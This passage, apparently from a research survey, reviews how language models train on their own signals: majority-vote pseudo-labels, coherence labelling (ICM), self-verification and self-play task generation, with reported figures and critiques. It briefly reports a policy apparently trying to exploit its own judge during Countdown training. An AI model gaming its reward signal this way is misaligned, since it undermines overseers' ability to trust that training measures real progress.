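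The experiments fit this analysis. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC, increasing the number of samples from 16 to 32 and then 64 made the pseudo-labels fluctuate less and training more stable. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025 shows the effect of bias. Nearly all its pseudo-labels were wrong throughout training, and its accuracy fell to zero even as the share of samples agreeing with the majority climbed towards 100%.

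Wang and colleagues also designed a training method that updates the model more cautiously when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best of three rival methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It still collapsed on AIME 2025 with the same small model, which is unsurprising, since caution about close votes addresses noise but not bias.

### Weak majorities

GRPO makes close votes more dangerous than they need to be. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, show that if a fraction f of the solutions matches the pseudo-label, each of them has an advantage of

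√((1 − f) / f)

GRPO reinforces each solution that reaches the most common answer more strongly when fewer samples agree on that answer. Each such solution has an advantage of 0.77 when five of eight samples agree, and 1.73 when only two do.

SCRL accepts the most common answer as correct only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise, no answer counts as correct. SCRL also marks some answers as wrong, on the reasoning that errors are easier to recognise than correct answers. It does this when an answer has less than 12.5% of the votes and the solutions leading to it have at least average token entropy. The entropy condition prevents SCRL from marking rare answers as wrong when the model reached them with confidence.

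With 32 votes per question, SCRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 26.9% on AIME 2025, against 16.8% for TTRL. With 64 votes, the gap was smaller (22.8% against 19.0%), as expected if noise is part of the problem. On the easier MATH-500, the two methods were level with 32 votes. The negative labels seem to matter most on hard questions. Qwen2.5-3B scored 8.4% on AIME 2025 with them and 1.2% without them, which is below its untrained score of 1.9%. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

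Strict thresholds can also discard useful votes. On Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 29.5% with SCRL and 31.6% with TTRL, using 32 votes. Yan and colleagues suggest that correct answers often differed in rounding or form, which split their votes and left too few questions with an accepted majority. SCRL's test also accepts wrong answers that have a large majority.

### Several right answers

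Some questions have more than one correct answer, such as a request for a prime number within a given range. If a model spreads its answers evenly over six valid primes, a majority vote picks one and penalises the other five. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MS-TTRL*, call this the "Frequency Conflict". An answer with few votes may be wrong, or it may be a valid alternative that training should preserve, and the vote count alone doesn't show which.

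They tested this on puzzles where they could list every valid solution. In one, a model is given the top view of a block structure and must work out how high each column could be. After TTRL, Qwen3-1.7B was right 99.9% of the time but found only 9% of the valid structures on average, because it kept giving the same one. In a puzzle about cause and effect, rewarding the two most common answers instead of one cut accuracy from almost 100% to 19%, and the model also found fewer valid solutions.

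MS-TTRL replaces the vote with the model's own checks. The model tests each distinct answer eight times by working backwards from it to the conditions of the problem. An answer that passes at least seven times counts as correct, and rare correct answers earn extra reward. On the block puzzle, this raised the share of valid structures found to 28% for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 9% to 57% for Qwen3-8B. On a set of maths questions with several valid numerical answers, MS-TTRL found 44% of the answers and TTRL found 34%, but the untrained model found more than either.

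### Text with no answer to count

EMPO uses clusters to extend voting to answers in ordinary language. Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained on 18,000 questions from subjects such as physics, economics and social science. EMPO put two answers in the same cluster if a small separate language model judged that they implied each other. This small model did not assess whether the answers were correct. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, rose from 32.1% to 50.1%.

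That test is multiple-choice. The team took the training questions from a dataset with reference answers and removed those with very long answers. The result therefore concerns questions with a fairly definite answer that can be phrased in many ways. Essays are harder, because two good essays on the same subject rarely imply each other. If a model wrote 12 essays and each formed its own cluster, every essay would earn a reward of 1/12, all the advantages would be zero, and the model would learn nothing. Looser clusters would make the rewards differ, but they would favour the kind of essay the model already writes most often, and there is little reason to expect that kind to be the best.

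## Consistency across questions and the model as its own judge

Two other signals, unlike majority voting, don't need repeated answers to the same question. One is coherence, or how well a model's answers to many different questions fit together. The other is the model's own judgment of a finished piece of work.

### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method for labeling a dataset of claims as true or false. A claim might be "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B". ICM searches for the set of labels that fits together best according to a pretrained model, one trained only to predict text. Wen and colleagues then train the model on those labels as if people had supplied them.

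ICM gives a set of labelled claims D the score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

The first term measures mutual predictability:

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. To compute one term of the sum, ICM puts the other labelled claims into the prompt as worked examples and takes the probability the model assigns to yᵢ. If four labels each get a probability of 0.9, P(D) is −0.42. If each gets 0.6, P(D) is −2.04. A high value suggests that the labels all follow one rule the model recognises.

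Calling every claim true would also make the labels easy to predict. The second term, I(D), therefore counts contradictions, using simple rules. Two different answers to one maths problem can't both be right, and response A can't be both better and worse than response B.

This penalty is weak when α is at its usual starting value of 50. A contradictory pair lowers the score by two points, because the sum counts the pair in both orders. Raising one label's probability from 0.90 to 0.94 is enough to offset that. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

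The search starts with about eight randomly labelled claims. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the higher probability given the other labelled claims, and resolves any contradiction by choosing the consistent combination with the highest score. It keeps the change if U(D) rises. If U(D) falls by d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks over the search. The probability of accepting a five-point fall is 61% at the first step and about 2% at the thousandth. Accepting some falls lets the search recover from poor initial labels. Even when all eight were wrong, accuracy on one dataset fell only moderately.

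### Comparisons with human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks with Llama 3.1 models. They compared it with true labels where these existed, and with labels from human annotators and from GPT-4o, a commercial model already trained with extensive human feedback. The figures are percentages of correct judgments on test questions.

| Task | True or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
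|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1 (true) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 (true) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Identifying the gender of a blog's author | 80.5 (true) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

On Alpaca, the human training labels came from one annotator per pair, while the test answers were the majority view of four. ICM therefore predicted the majority view better than labels from single annotators did. The blog task is closer to the situation that motivates this research, where people can't supply good labels. Five annotators averaged only 60% on it, but the true answers were on record, so the team could confirm that the model was better at the task than the annotators.

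ICM's labels also worked better than true labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. ICM's mistakes apparently harm training less, perhaps because they follow the model's own understanding of the task.

Labels produced by ICM can supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues used a variant of ICM with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses, and trained a reward model on those labels. They trained a second reward model on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. They then used each reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes. A third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored the two assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

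This result depends on the Opus reward model being a good judge. When the team tested the two Sonnet reward models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. Its advantage was clearest on two difficult subsets, where it scored 66% and most of the others were close to guessing. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM had done slightly better than human labels. An earlier version of the work from Anthropic reported that the Haiku assistant trained with ICM won 60% of head-to-head comparisons. Between these two models, good human labels were more valuable for the stronger one. Wen and colleagues expect the reverse once models are far better than people at the task.

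### How much of the gain comes from coherence

The later paper *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* suggests that much of ICM's success on these datasets has a simpler explanation. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including one of ICM's original authors, prompted pretrained models with a few randomly labelled examples, which show the kind of task but give no information about the right answers. This alone closed 53–93% of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples.

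They then labelled some claims, used those labels as examples for labelling the next batch, and removed contradictions after each round. This closed 83–100% of the gap without calculating ICM's score, and it used much less compute. Running ICM on 256 examples took hours on four high-end processors because each step has to recalculate the probabilities of all the existing labels.

The team had trouble reproducing ICM. With the original code and settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. On the blog task, it peaked at about 65% and gradually fell to 60%. Stopping at the peak would require true labels to identify it.

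TruthfulQA has a different problem. Wen and colleagues describe the rule there as a ban on two different answers both being true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule actually uses the true labels, which the method is supposed to work without. It requires two answers to get the same predicted label if their true labels match, and opposite predicted labels if they don't. So if the model recognises one of four false answers as false, the rule labels the other three correctly as well.

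True labels also worked better than the simple unsupervised methods when the training set was larger. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, training on true labels gained roughly ten percentage points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing and some fell to 50–55%, close to guessing. The team did not run ICM at that size. They suggest that small training sets mainly bring out abilities the model already has, while large ones teach it something new, which requires outside labels.

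### Coherent but false

ICM's score includes no measure of truth. Wen and colleagues showed one consequence with pairs of poems, where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They asked only which poem was better, so the model had no way to infer this private preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM can only find concepts that are salient to the model, meaning those it readily draws on when it reads the task.

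A more troubling case arises when another concept is more salient than the intended one. Suppose a model has to label 100 claims as true or false, and it could label them by fact or by popular belief, in both cases without contradictions. If the model predicts each label from the others with probability 0.95 under popular belief and 0.90 under the truth, the scores at α = 50 are about −256 and −527, so ICM selects the popular-belief labelling. Labelling more claims of the same kind widens the gap. TruthfulQA, which consists of questions about misconceptions, should be a good test for this problem, but the leak of true labels makes ICM's high score there hard to interpret.

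Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical account of when coherence should lead to truth. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log-probability under the pretrained model, adding the answers one at a time:

χ = Σₙ log₂ p(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

ICM's P(D) is similar, but it conditions each answer on all the others, not just the earlier ones. The most coherent set of answers may leave out the answer that is most likely on its own. In one example, mayonnaise on both burgers and fries has a joint probability of 0.3, while mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has 0.175. The first pair is more coherent, even though ketchup is the more likely choice when fries are considered alone (0.35 against 0.3).

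Their main guarantee covers learning from N true labels with coherence as an additional criterion. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of the chosen answers is at least

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

where G = −2χ* + log₂ e, and χ* is the coherence of the true answers. The guarantee is strong when the pretrained model already finds the truth coherent, and weak when it doesn't. With no true labels at all it says nothing, and for that case Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture. They locate the source of the apparent self-improvement in pretraining, where the model absorbed its supervision from human text. If that text repeats an error consistently, the error may be coherent too.

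In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with this kind of competition. One contained political statements with two unrelated labels, factual accuracy and political leaning. Every method they tested followed a prompt about political leaning, but when the prompt was about factual accuracy, almost every method still produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. In another test they added a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, and most methods lost more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation, which is presumably less salient, usually caused a drop of less than five points.

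Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM itself. They used a method that needs less compute, feeding a model's labels back as examples, which had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work. This method was among those that followed political leaning, although it resisted a competing feature in a third dataset, of offensive comments. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering. Still, this is the failure one would expect from the score, and nobody would notice it without true labels.

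### When a verdict adds information

A model can also read its own finished answer and judge it. Whether this helps depends on the generation-verification gap, which Song and colleagues defined in 2024 as the improvement a model gets from filtering or reweighting its outputs by its own verdicts. Let p(y) be the probability of output y, u(y) its true quality and v(y) the model's verdict, with higher values for better work. Reweighting each output by its verdict changes the average quality by

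gap = E[u·v] / E[v] − E[u] = Cov(u, v) / E[v]

with all averages taken over the model's outputs. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, and as a judge it approves 80% of the correct solutions and 30% of the incorrect ones. Of the approved solutions, 64% are correct, so the gap is 24 percentage points.

A model can judge its own answers accurately without providing a useful training signal. If it answers correctly 90% of the time and approves every answer, its verdicts are 90% accurate, but the gap is zero because it approves right and wrong answers alike. The verdicts help only if the model rates better answers higher than worse ones, and in GRPO it must do so among answers to the same question.

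That is plausible when checking uses a different and easier procedure from solving. Finding the roots of an equation can be hard, but checking a proposed root by substitution takes one line. Such a check can also favour a correct answer that appears in only a few samples, whereas a majority vote would penalise it. Checking helps less with an obscure date, because a model that can't reliably recall the date has little to check its answer against.

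*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks feedback signals by strength, from formal verifiers down to a model's unaided assessment of itself. It reports that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. Unaided correction still seems to help somewhat when a model revisits explicit constraints that it can check one by one.

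### Human standards behind self-judging

The best-known self-judging systems began with human help. Self-Rewarding Language Models started from Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on human-written instructions and responses. The researchers also trained the model to judge responses, using only sample evaluations whose scores agreed with human rankings. After that, the model's own scores determined the training pairs, and each round of training changed how it judged as well as how it wrote. The researchers did not use new human rankings to correct its judgments between rounds.

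Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, judges its own responses to open-ended requests such as creative writing. It compares pairs of responses against written rubrics, some general and some that human annotators wrote for particular kinds of task. The model first learned to judge from preference data. During reinforcement learning, the team kept updating the judge with results from tasks that a program could check. The team hopes this also improves the model's judgment of writing, which a program cannot check, but success on the checkable tasks cannot show that it does.

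DeepSeekMath-V2 judges mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer is not enough. Experts scored proofs as sound, partly sound or flawed, and DeepSeek trained a verifier to predict those scores. Because a verifier can give a bad proof the right score while inventing a fault, DeepSeek also trained a second verifier, again starting from expert judgments, to check whether the reported faults were real. The model that writes the proofs also assesses them, and it earns reward both for good proofs and for assessments that match the verifier's. It therefore loses reward if it claims that a flawed proof is perfect. In later rounds, repeated automatic checks replaced the experts in labelling new proofs.

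In all three systems, human judgments shaped the judge before its verdicts were used as rewards. The systems show that a limited amount of human judgment can be used to score far more training examples than people could score themselves, but they are not evidence that a model can develop sound standards without human judgment.

### The Countdown experiment

He and colleagues tested self-judging in a simpler setting, the number puzzle Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. For example, given the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, one solution is 3 × 7 + 5. The model may need several attempts to find this expression but can check it with two operations.

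He et al. trained two small pretrained models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. In the self-verification runs, the model wrote a solution and then answered a second prompt asking whether it was correct. This yes-or-no answer was the reward. Comparison runs used the same training with either an entropy reward, based on the probability of the model's own output, or the true result from a program. Self-verification led to clearly higher accuracy than the entropy reward in both models, but the team does not claim that it equalled training on true results.

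They also tracked reward accuracy, the share of verdicts that matched the true result. It fell to a low around step 200, then recovered and settled above 50%. Meanwhile, the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising. They interpret the dip as the policy trying to exploit the judge, and the recovery as a sign that it had learned to solve the puzzles instead.

The recovery in reward accuracy is weaker evidence than the rise in solved puzzles, because reward accuracy can improve even if the judge doesn't. A judge that approves 90% of correct solutions and 50% of incorrect ones is right 58% of the time when the solver succeeds on 20% of puzzles, and 78% of the time when the solver succeeds on 70%. The steady rise in solved puzzles suggests that the verdicts carried some information about correctness, since training on unrelated verdicts would probably do little to improve the model.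 It also shows that training on a model's own verdicts can succeed despite a period when those verdicts are poor, at least on a task where solutions are very easy to check.

He and colleagues tried two wordings of the verification prompt, and the 1.7B pretrained model learned with only one of them. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, improving from above 60% to over 80% accuracy, and it started out more accurate than the pretrained model ended up. They conclude that self-verification depends on the ability to follow instructions, which usually comes from earlier training on human data. They could tell which prompt worked because they had a program that gave the true results. Without such a program, the reward might look just as good with a failing prompt.

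There is a case for classing self-verification as an external reward, as He and colleagues do. The verdict is about whether the expression equals the target, not how probable the expression was under the model, so a solution with low probability can still pass. This distinguishes self-verification from confidence and agreement rewards, and the experiment suggests that the difference matters in practice.

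But their argument for external rewards is that a verifier stays equally reliable however sophisticated the model's outputs become. That is true of a calculator, but the accuracy of the judge in this experiment varied during training, and its usefulness depended on how a question was phrased. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for checks with a guarantee of soundness and call the rest judges, which would make this one a judge. Yang and colleagues sort rewards by the source of the evidence, which here was entirely the model. Self-verification is better described as a self-generated reward on a task that happens to allow an external check. Its success on Countdown supports the idea that models can exploit easy checks, but it isn't evidence that calculators, compilers or proof checkers are reliable, and their reliability doesn't extend to self-verification.

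## Tasks that the model sets itself

In most of the methods so far, people wrote the tasks. In self-play, a proposer writes a batch of tasks, a filter discards the unusable ones, and a solver attempts each of the rest several times. The solver earns reward for right answers, and the proposer earns it for tasks of a suitable difficulty, judged by how the solver did on them. Training then updates both roles, and the updated proposer writes the next batch. Often a single model plays both roles under different prompts.

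A dataset written by people comes with answers and usually some assurance that the questions make sense, but a self-play system has to get both from another source.

### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets both from a Python interpreter. Each task hides either the input or the output of a program, and the solver has to supply it.

| Task | The proposer writes | The solver sees | What counts as right |
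|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the output | A program and an input | The program and the input | The output that the interpreter computed |
| Infer the input | A program and an input | The program and its output | Any input that gives the same output |
| Infer the program | New inputs for an earlier program, and a description | The description and half of the input-output pairs | A program that fits all the pairs |

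Suppose the program sorts a list of numbers and returns the largest gap between neighbours. Given the input 3, 10, 4, the output is 6. A solver that has to infer the input could answer 0, 6, which also has a largest gap of 6. In the third kind of task, a program that just lists the visible pairs as special cases fails on the hidden pairs.

Before a task enters training, the interpreter runs its program. The program must finish without an error, return something, avoid certain packages that could harm the system, and give the same output on two runs. That output becomes the reference answer, so the proposer can set a task without knowing its solution.

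If s is the solver's success rate on a task, the proposer's reward is

reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.75, and one that it gets right in four earns 0.5. Tasks that the solver always or never solves earn nothing, because it learns little from them. Invalid proposals and wrong answers receive small penalties.

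Training starts from one trivial program, which returns its own input. Every valid task is saved. When the proposer writes a new task, its prompt includes a few saved tasks and an instruction to write something different.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained several Qwen2.5 models and one Llama model, then tested them on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the mean of the programming and mathematics averages.

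| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The largest gains were in mathematics, although every training task was about a program. Models that other groups had trained on human-curated programming problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. The Llama model gained the least and also produced some worrying text during training.

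Absolute Zero's main claim is that its best 7B model beat every comparable model trained on human-curated problems by at least 1.8 points overall. The runner-up, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 problems, but it started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, while Absolute Zero's best model started from the Coder version. Starting from the plain version, Absolute Zero scored 46.8, below Open-Reasoner-Zero and level with Qwen's own instruction-tuned model (46.7). Starting from the Coder version, it beat two models trained on 22,000 curated programming problems, which scored 42.4 and 44.3. On Llama, it scored 19.2, compared with 20.5 for training on human-written maths problems. Self-written tasks therefore came close to human-written ones and sometimes did better, which is a notable result but more modest than the paper's main claim.

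### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, do without an interpreter. They make two copies of one pretrained model and train them separately, one as proposer and one as solver. The proposer writes maths problems in ordinary language. The solver answers each problem ten times, and a majority vote supplies the pseudo-label, as in TTRL. If p is the share of answers that match the pseudo-label, the proposer's reward is

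reward = 1 − 2 · |p − ½|

The proposer receives the highest reward, 1.0, when half of the solver's answers match, such as four of eight. If only two of eight match, it receives 0.5. Absolute Zero's rule instead gives a higher reward for two matches than for four.

The two rules also differ in that Absolute Zero counts correct answers, while R-Zero counts answers that agree. The solver's answers can disagree because a problem is hard or because it is ambiguous. If half the answers follow one reading of a vague question and half follow another, R-Zero gives the proposer the maximum reward. The R-Zero paper justifies its rule with a theoretical result that the solver has most to learn when its reward varies most, which happens at a success rate of one half. That argument applies to agreement only to the extent that agreement indicates correctness.

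In each round, the proposer first trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed. The proposer then writes 8,000 problems, and the system keeps those on which between three and seven of the solver's ten answers agree. The solver trains on these problems and their pseudo-labels for 15 steps. The filter removes easy problems and many vague ones, on which answers vary widely. Without the filter, Qwen3-4B-Base's average on three general reasoning benchmarks fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

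After three rounds of R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 42.6 to 49.9 on seven maths benchmarks and from 26.3 to 31.2 on the general ones. These figures don't match the gains of 6.5 and 7.5 points given in the abstract. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 48.6 to 53.7. Two OctoThinker models, which other researchers had built by training Llama models further, gained 2.7 and 2.1 points. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 50.6 in mathematics after training on human-labelled problems, less than a point above its score with R-Zero.

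Some of the gain didn't depend on training the proposer. With problems from the untrained proposer, the 8B model reached 52.1 and made about two-thirds of its total improvement. The 4B model made about a third of its improvement this way.

R-Zero's pseudo-labels became less accurate as its problems got harder. Huang, Yu and colleagues took 200 problems from each of the first three rounds and used GPT-4o's answers as the truth. The pseudo-labels were right 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The first-round solver got 59% of first-round problems right but 47% of third-round ones, so the problems had become harder for it. In a second check, which used Google's Gemini as the reference, label accuracy was 71%, 56% and 49%, then 42% in a fourth round. Both reference models can be wrong about difficult or badly posed problems, so the accuracy levels are uncertain,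 but they fell in both checks.

In the fourth round the 4B model's maths average also fell, from 49.1 to 46.5. Wrong labels are a likely cause, but they can't be the only one. A 0.6B model began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were right, whereas the 4B model was still improving when only 49% of its labels were right. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that models training only on their own output also lose diversity or amplify their biases. Results were worse when one model played both roles with shared weights. The share of its labels that were right fell from 63% in the first round to 33% in the third, and its score fell after the first round.

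R-Zero still needs problems with a definite final answer, because it counts votes among answers, and that doesn't work for essays. *J-Zero*, from August 2026, adds a judge to the proposer and solver. The judge's verdict replaces the vote count, so the method again depends on how good the judge is.

### Bringing in outside information

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that self-play "from zero" can't take a model beyond its existing knowledge and the rules of its environment. In their thought experiment, a learner with only a Python interpreter could master every detail of Python and still know nothing about the software people have built with it. They and another team at Meta therefore give the proposer material that the solver can't see.

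In *SPICE*, by Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), the proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 web documents and writes a question with an answer taken from the passage. The question can be multiple-choice or have a short answer such as a number. The same model then acts as the solver and has to answer without the passage. Because the proposer has the passage, it can ask about things that the model couldn't have recalled by itself.

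One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question whose answer was the Moon's diameter. A later question described an imaginary planet whose moon produces perfect eclipses, gave the moon's size and distance, and called for the distance to the star. The answer was still a number from the passage, but the solver had to calculate it from the proportions.

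SPICE improved all four models in the test, by 5.7 to 11.9 points on an average of 11 maths and general reasoning benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also ran the two earlier systems themselves:

| Starting model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
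| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

The size of these gains depends partly on how the researchers tested the untrained models. On GSM8K, Liu and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B-Base at 72.6%, while Huang, Yu and colleagues measured the same model at 87.8%. The comparison between the three systems is more reliable because it uses the same tests for all of them.

Part of SPICE's advantage comes from the documents. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base, the same method scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without. Maths documents alone helped mostly in mathematics, and general documents mostly elsewhere. Training the proposer also helped. SPICE scored 44.9, compared with 43.0 for a version in which a much larger fixed model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, wrote the questions.

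A document is a weaker check than an interpreter. SPICE accepts a question if its format is right and a program can read it, but doesn't confirm that the number from the passage answers the question. The more the proposer elaborates, as in the eclipse example, the more the answer key depends on the model's own reasoning.

Self-play SWE-RL instead uses real software, giving CWM, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, a code repository in a sandbox. As proposer, the model works out how to run the repository's tests, plants a bug, and weakens the tests so that they no longer detect it. As solver, it receives the damaged code and the part of the tests that the proposer removed, and must write a fix that passes the original tests.

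Before the solver starts, automatic checks run the code. Tests that passed before must fail once the bug is in place, and the weakened tests must hide some of those failures. Each file that the proposer changed must also contribute to the bug, so undoing the change to that file alone must fix at least one failing test. The system also deletes the repository's version history so that the solver can't look up the original code. A failed repair can become a new bug for the solver to fix, which adds the kind of mistakes programmers make while working.

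Wei and colleagues report gains of 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. Throughout training, the self-play model also scored higher than one that learned in the same repositories from human-written problem descriptions and tests. Its skill carried over to a new format, since the benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language and the model had been given only tests during training.

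This system uses no human-written tasks, but it depends heavily on code that people wrote, and its checks require test files that were already in the repository. The model therefore learns from programmers' decisions about what their software should do, even though no one recorded those decisions as training data.

*Agent0* (2025) lets the model use tools, which bring outside information into the training loop. It starts two agents from the same pretrained model and has them compete, with no external dataset.

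### How much the proposer's reward matters

The four main systems disagree about which tasks deserve the most reward. SPICE uses a bell-shaped function of the variance in the solver's results, which peaks when half the attempts succeed. Self-play SWE-RL gives 1 − 1.8s for a bug that the solver repairs in a fraction s of its attempts, −0.8 if it always or never succeeds, and −1 if the bug fails the checks. For eight attempts, the rules give:

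| Successes out of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero (matching answers) | SPICE | Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cannot occur | 0.04 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 | −0.35 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.80 |

Absolute Zero's rule looks as if it favours tasks that are almost impossible, but sampling softens this. If the solver's true chance of success is q, eight attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)⁸, and then the proposer gets nothing. Its expected reward is

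(1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸

which is highest when q is about 0.26. A task that the solver can do 5% of the time would earn 0.95 if the system knew the true rate, but earns only 0.29 on average with eight attempts.

Experiments have given conflicting results on how much the choice of proposer reward matters. Liu and colleagues kept SPICE's documents and changed only this reward. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 40.7 with Absolute Zero's rule, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 44.9 with SPICE's own variance rule. They credit the variance rule with capturing the full spread of the solver's answers. But it marks each answer only as right or wrong, so the variance depends only on the success rate. A likelier reason for the poor result with Absolute Zero's rule is faulty answer keys. If a document question has the wrong answer attached, the solver will rarely match it, and a rule that rewards failure will encourage more such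 questions. This problem doesn't arise when an interpreter computes the answers.

In Self-play SWE-RL, the model did almost as well when Wei and colleagues rewarded the proposer only for passing the checks, and not for the solver's results. They suggest that the proposer can learn little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. Zhao, Wu and colleagues found a similarly small difference when they trained only the solver, with an overall score of 45.4 against 46.8 when they trained both roles. In both experiments one model played both roles, so the proposer still changed as the solver learned.

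Later papers try to improve on the split vote. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) has several versions of the solver answer each question and adds a reward for disagreement between them. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images using tools, argues that a split vote measures only how confused the solver is. A confusing question may not need a tool, so practising on it may not teach the model to use one.

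### Which tasks may enter training

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have paid too much attention to rewards and too little to the data gate, the filter that determines which tasks enter training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict what Python functions print, using a loop modelled on Absolute Zero, and varied the gate and both rewards.

When the gate is on, a program enters training only if it runs and prints the same output twice. Otherwise, any proposal that the system can parse enters. The solver's reward is either correctness (whether its answer matches the interpreter's output) or agreement (the share of its 16 attempts that give the same answer). The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the interpreter's output or the answer that the proposer supplied with its program.

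The team ran seven of the eight possible combinations, then repeated them in a toy language with 15 operators, where every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. Each score is the fraction of test questions answered correctly.

| Gate | Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Interpreter | Correctness | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
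| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter | Correctness | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | Correctness | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Untrained model | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |

In Python, the three runs with the gate all learned, and the four without it all collapsed. With the gate on, replacing correctness with agreement lowered performance by only four points.

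Without the gate, the two solver rewards fail for different reasons. A solver rewarded for agreement can settle on any answer that all its attempts share, and training then no longer corrects it. Within about 200 steps, runs with this reward had nearly perfect agreement but almost no correct answers. Agreement rewards can cause a similar collapse on human-written problems.

A solver rewarded for correctness fails when the proposer starts to write programs whose output depends on chance or on details of the machine, because such programs have no single correct output. For example, Python may print the items of a set in a different order each time the program runs. The solver can't learn to predict such an output, and a reward based on comparing its answer with one run is mostly noise.

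Results from the toy language support this explanation, because its programs can't be ambiguous. Without the gate, solvers rewarded for correctness stayed near the untrained model's score, while solvers rewarded for agreement fell well below it. Pu and colleagues call the gate redundant for solvers rewarded for correctness. It may be redundant for preventing collapse, but those solvers didn't clearly learn anything without it. The runs with the gate ended seven to ten points above the untrained model. With 150 test questions, each score has a standard error of about four points, so even that gain is uncertain.

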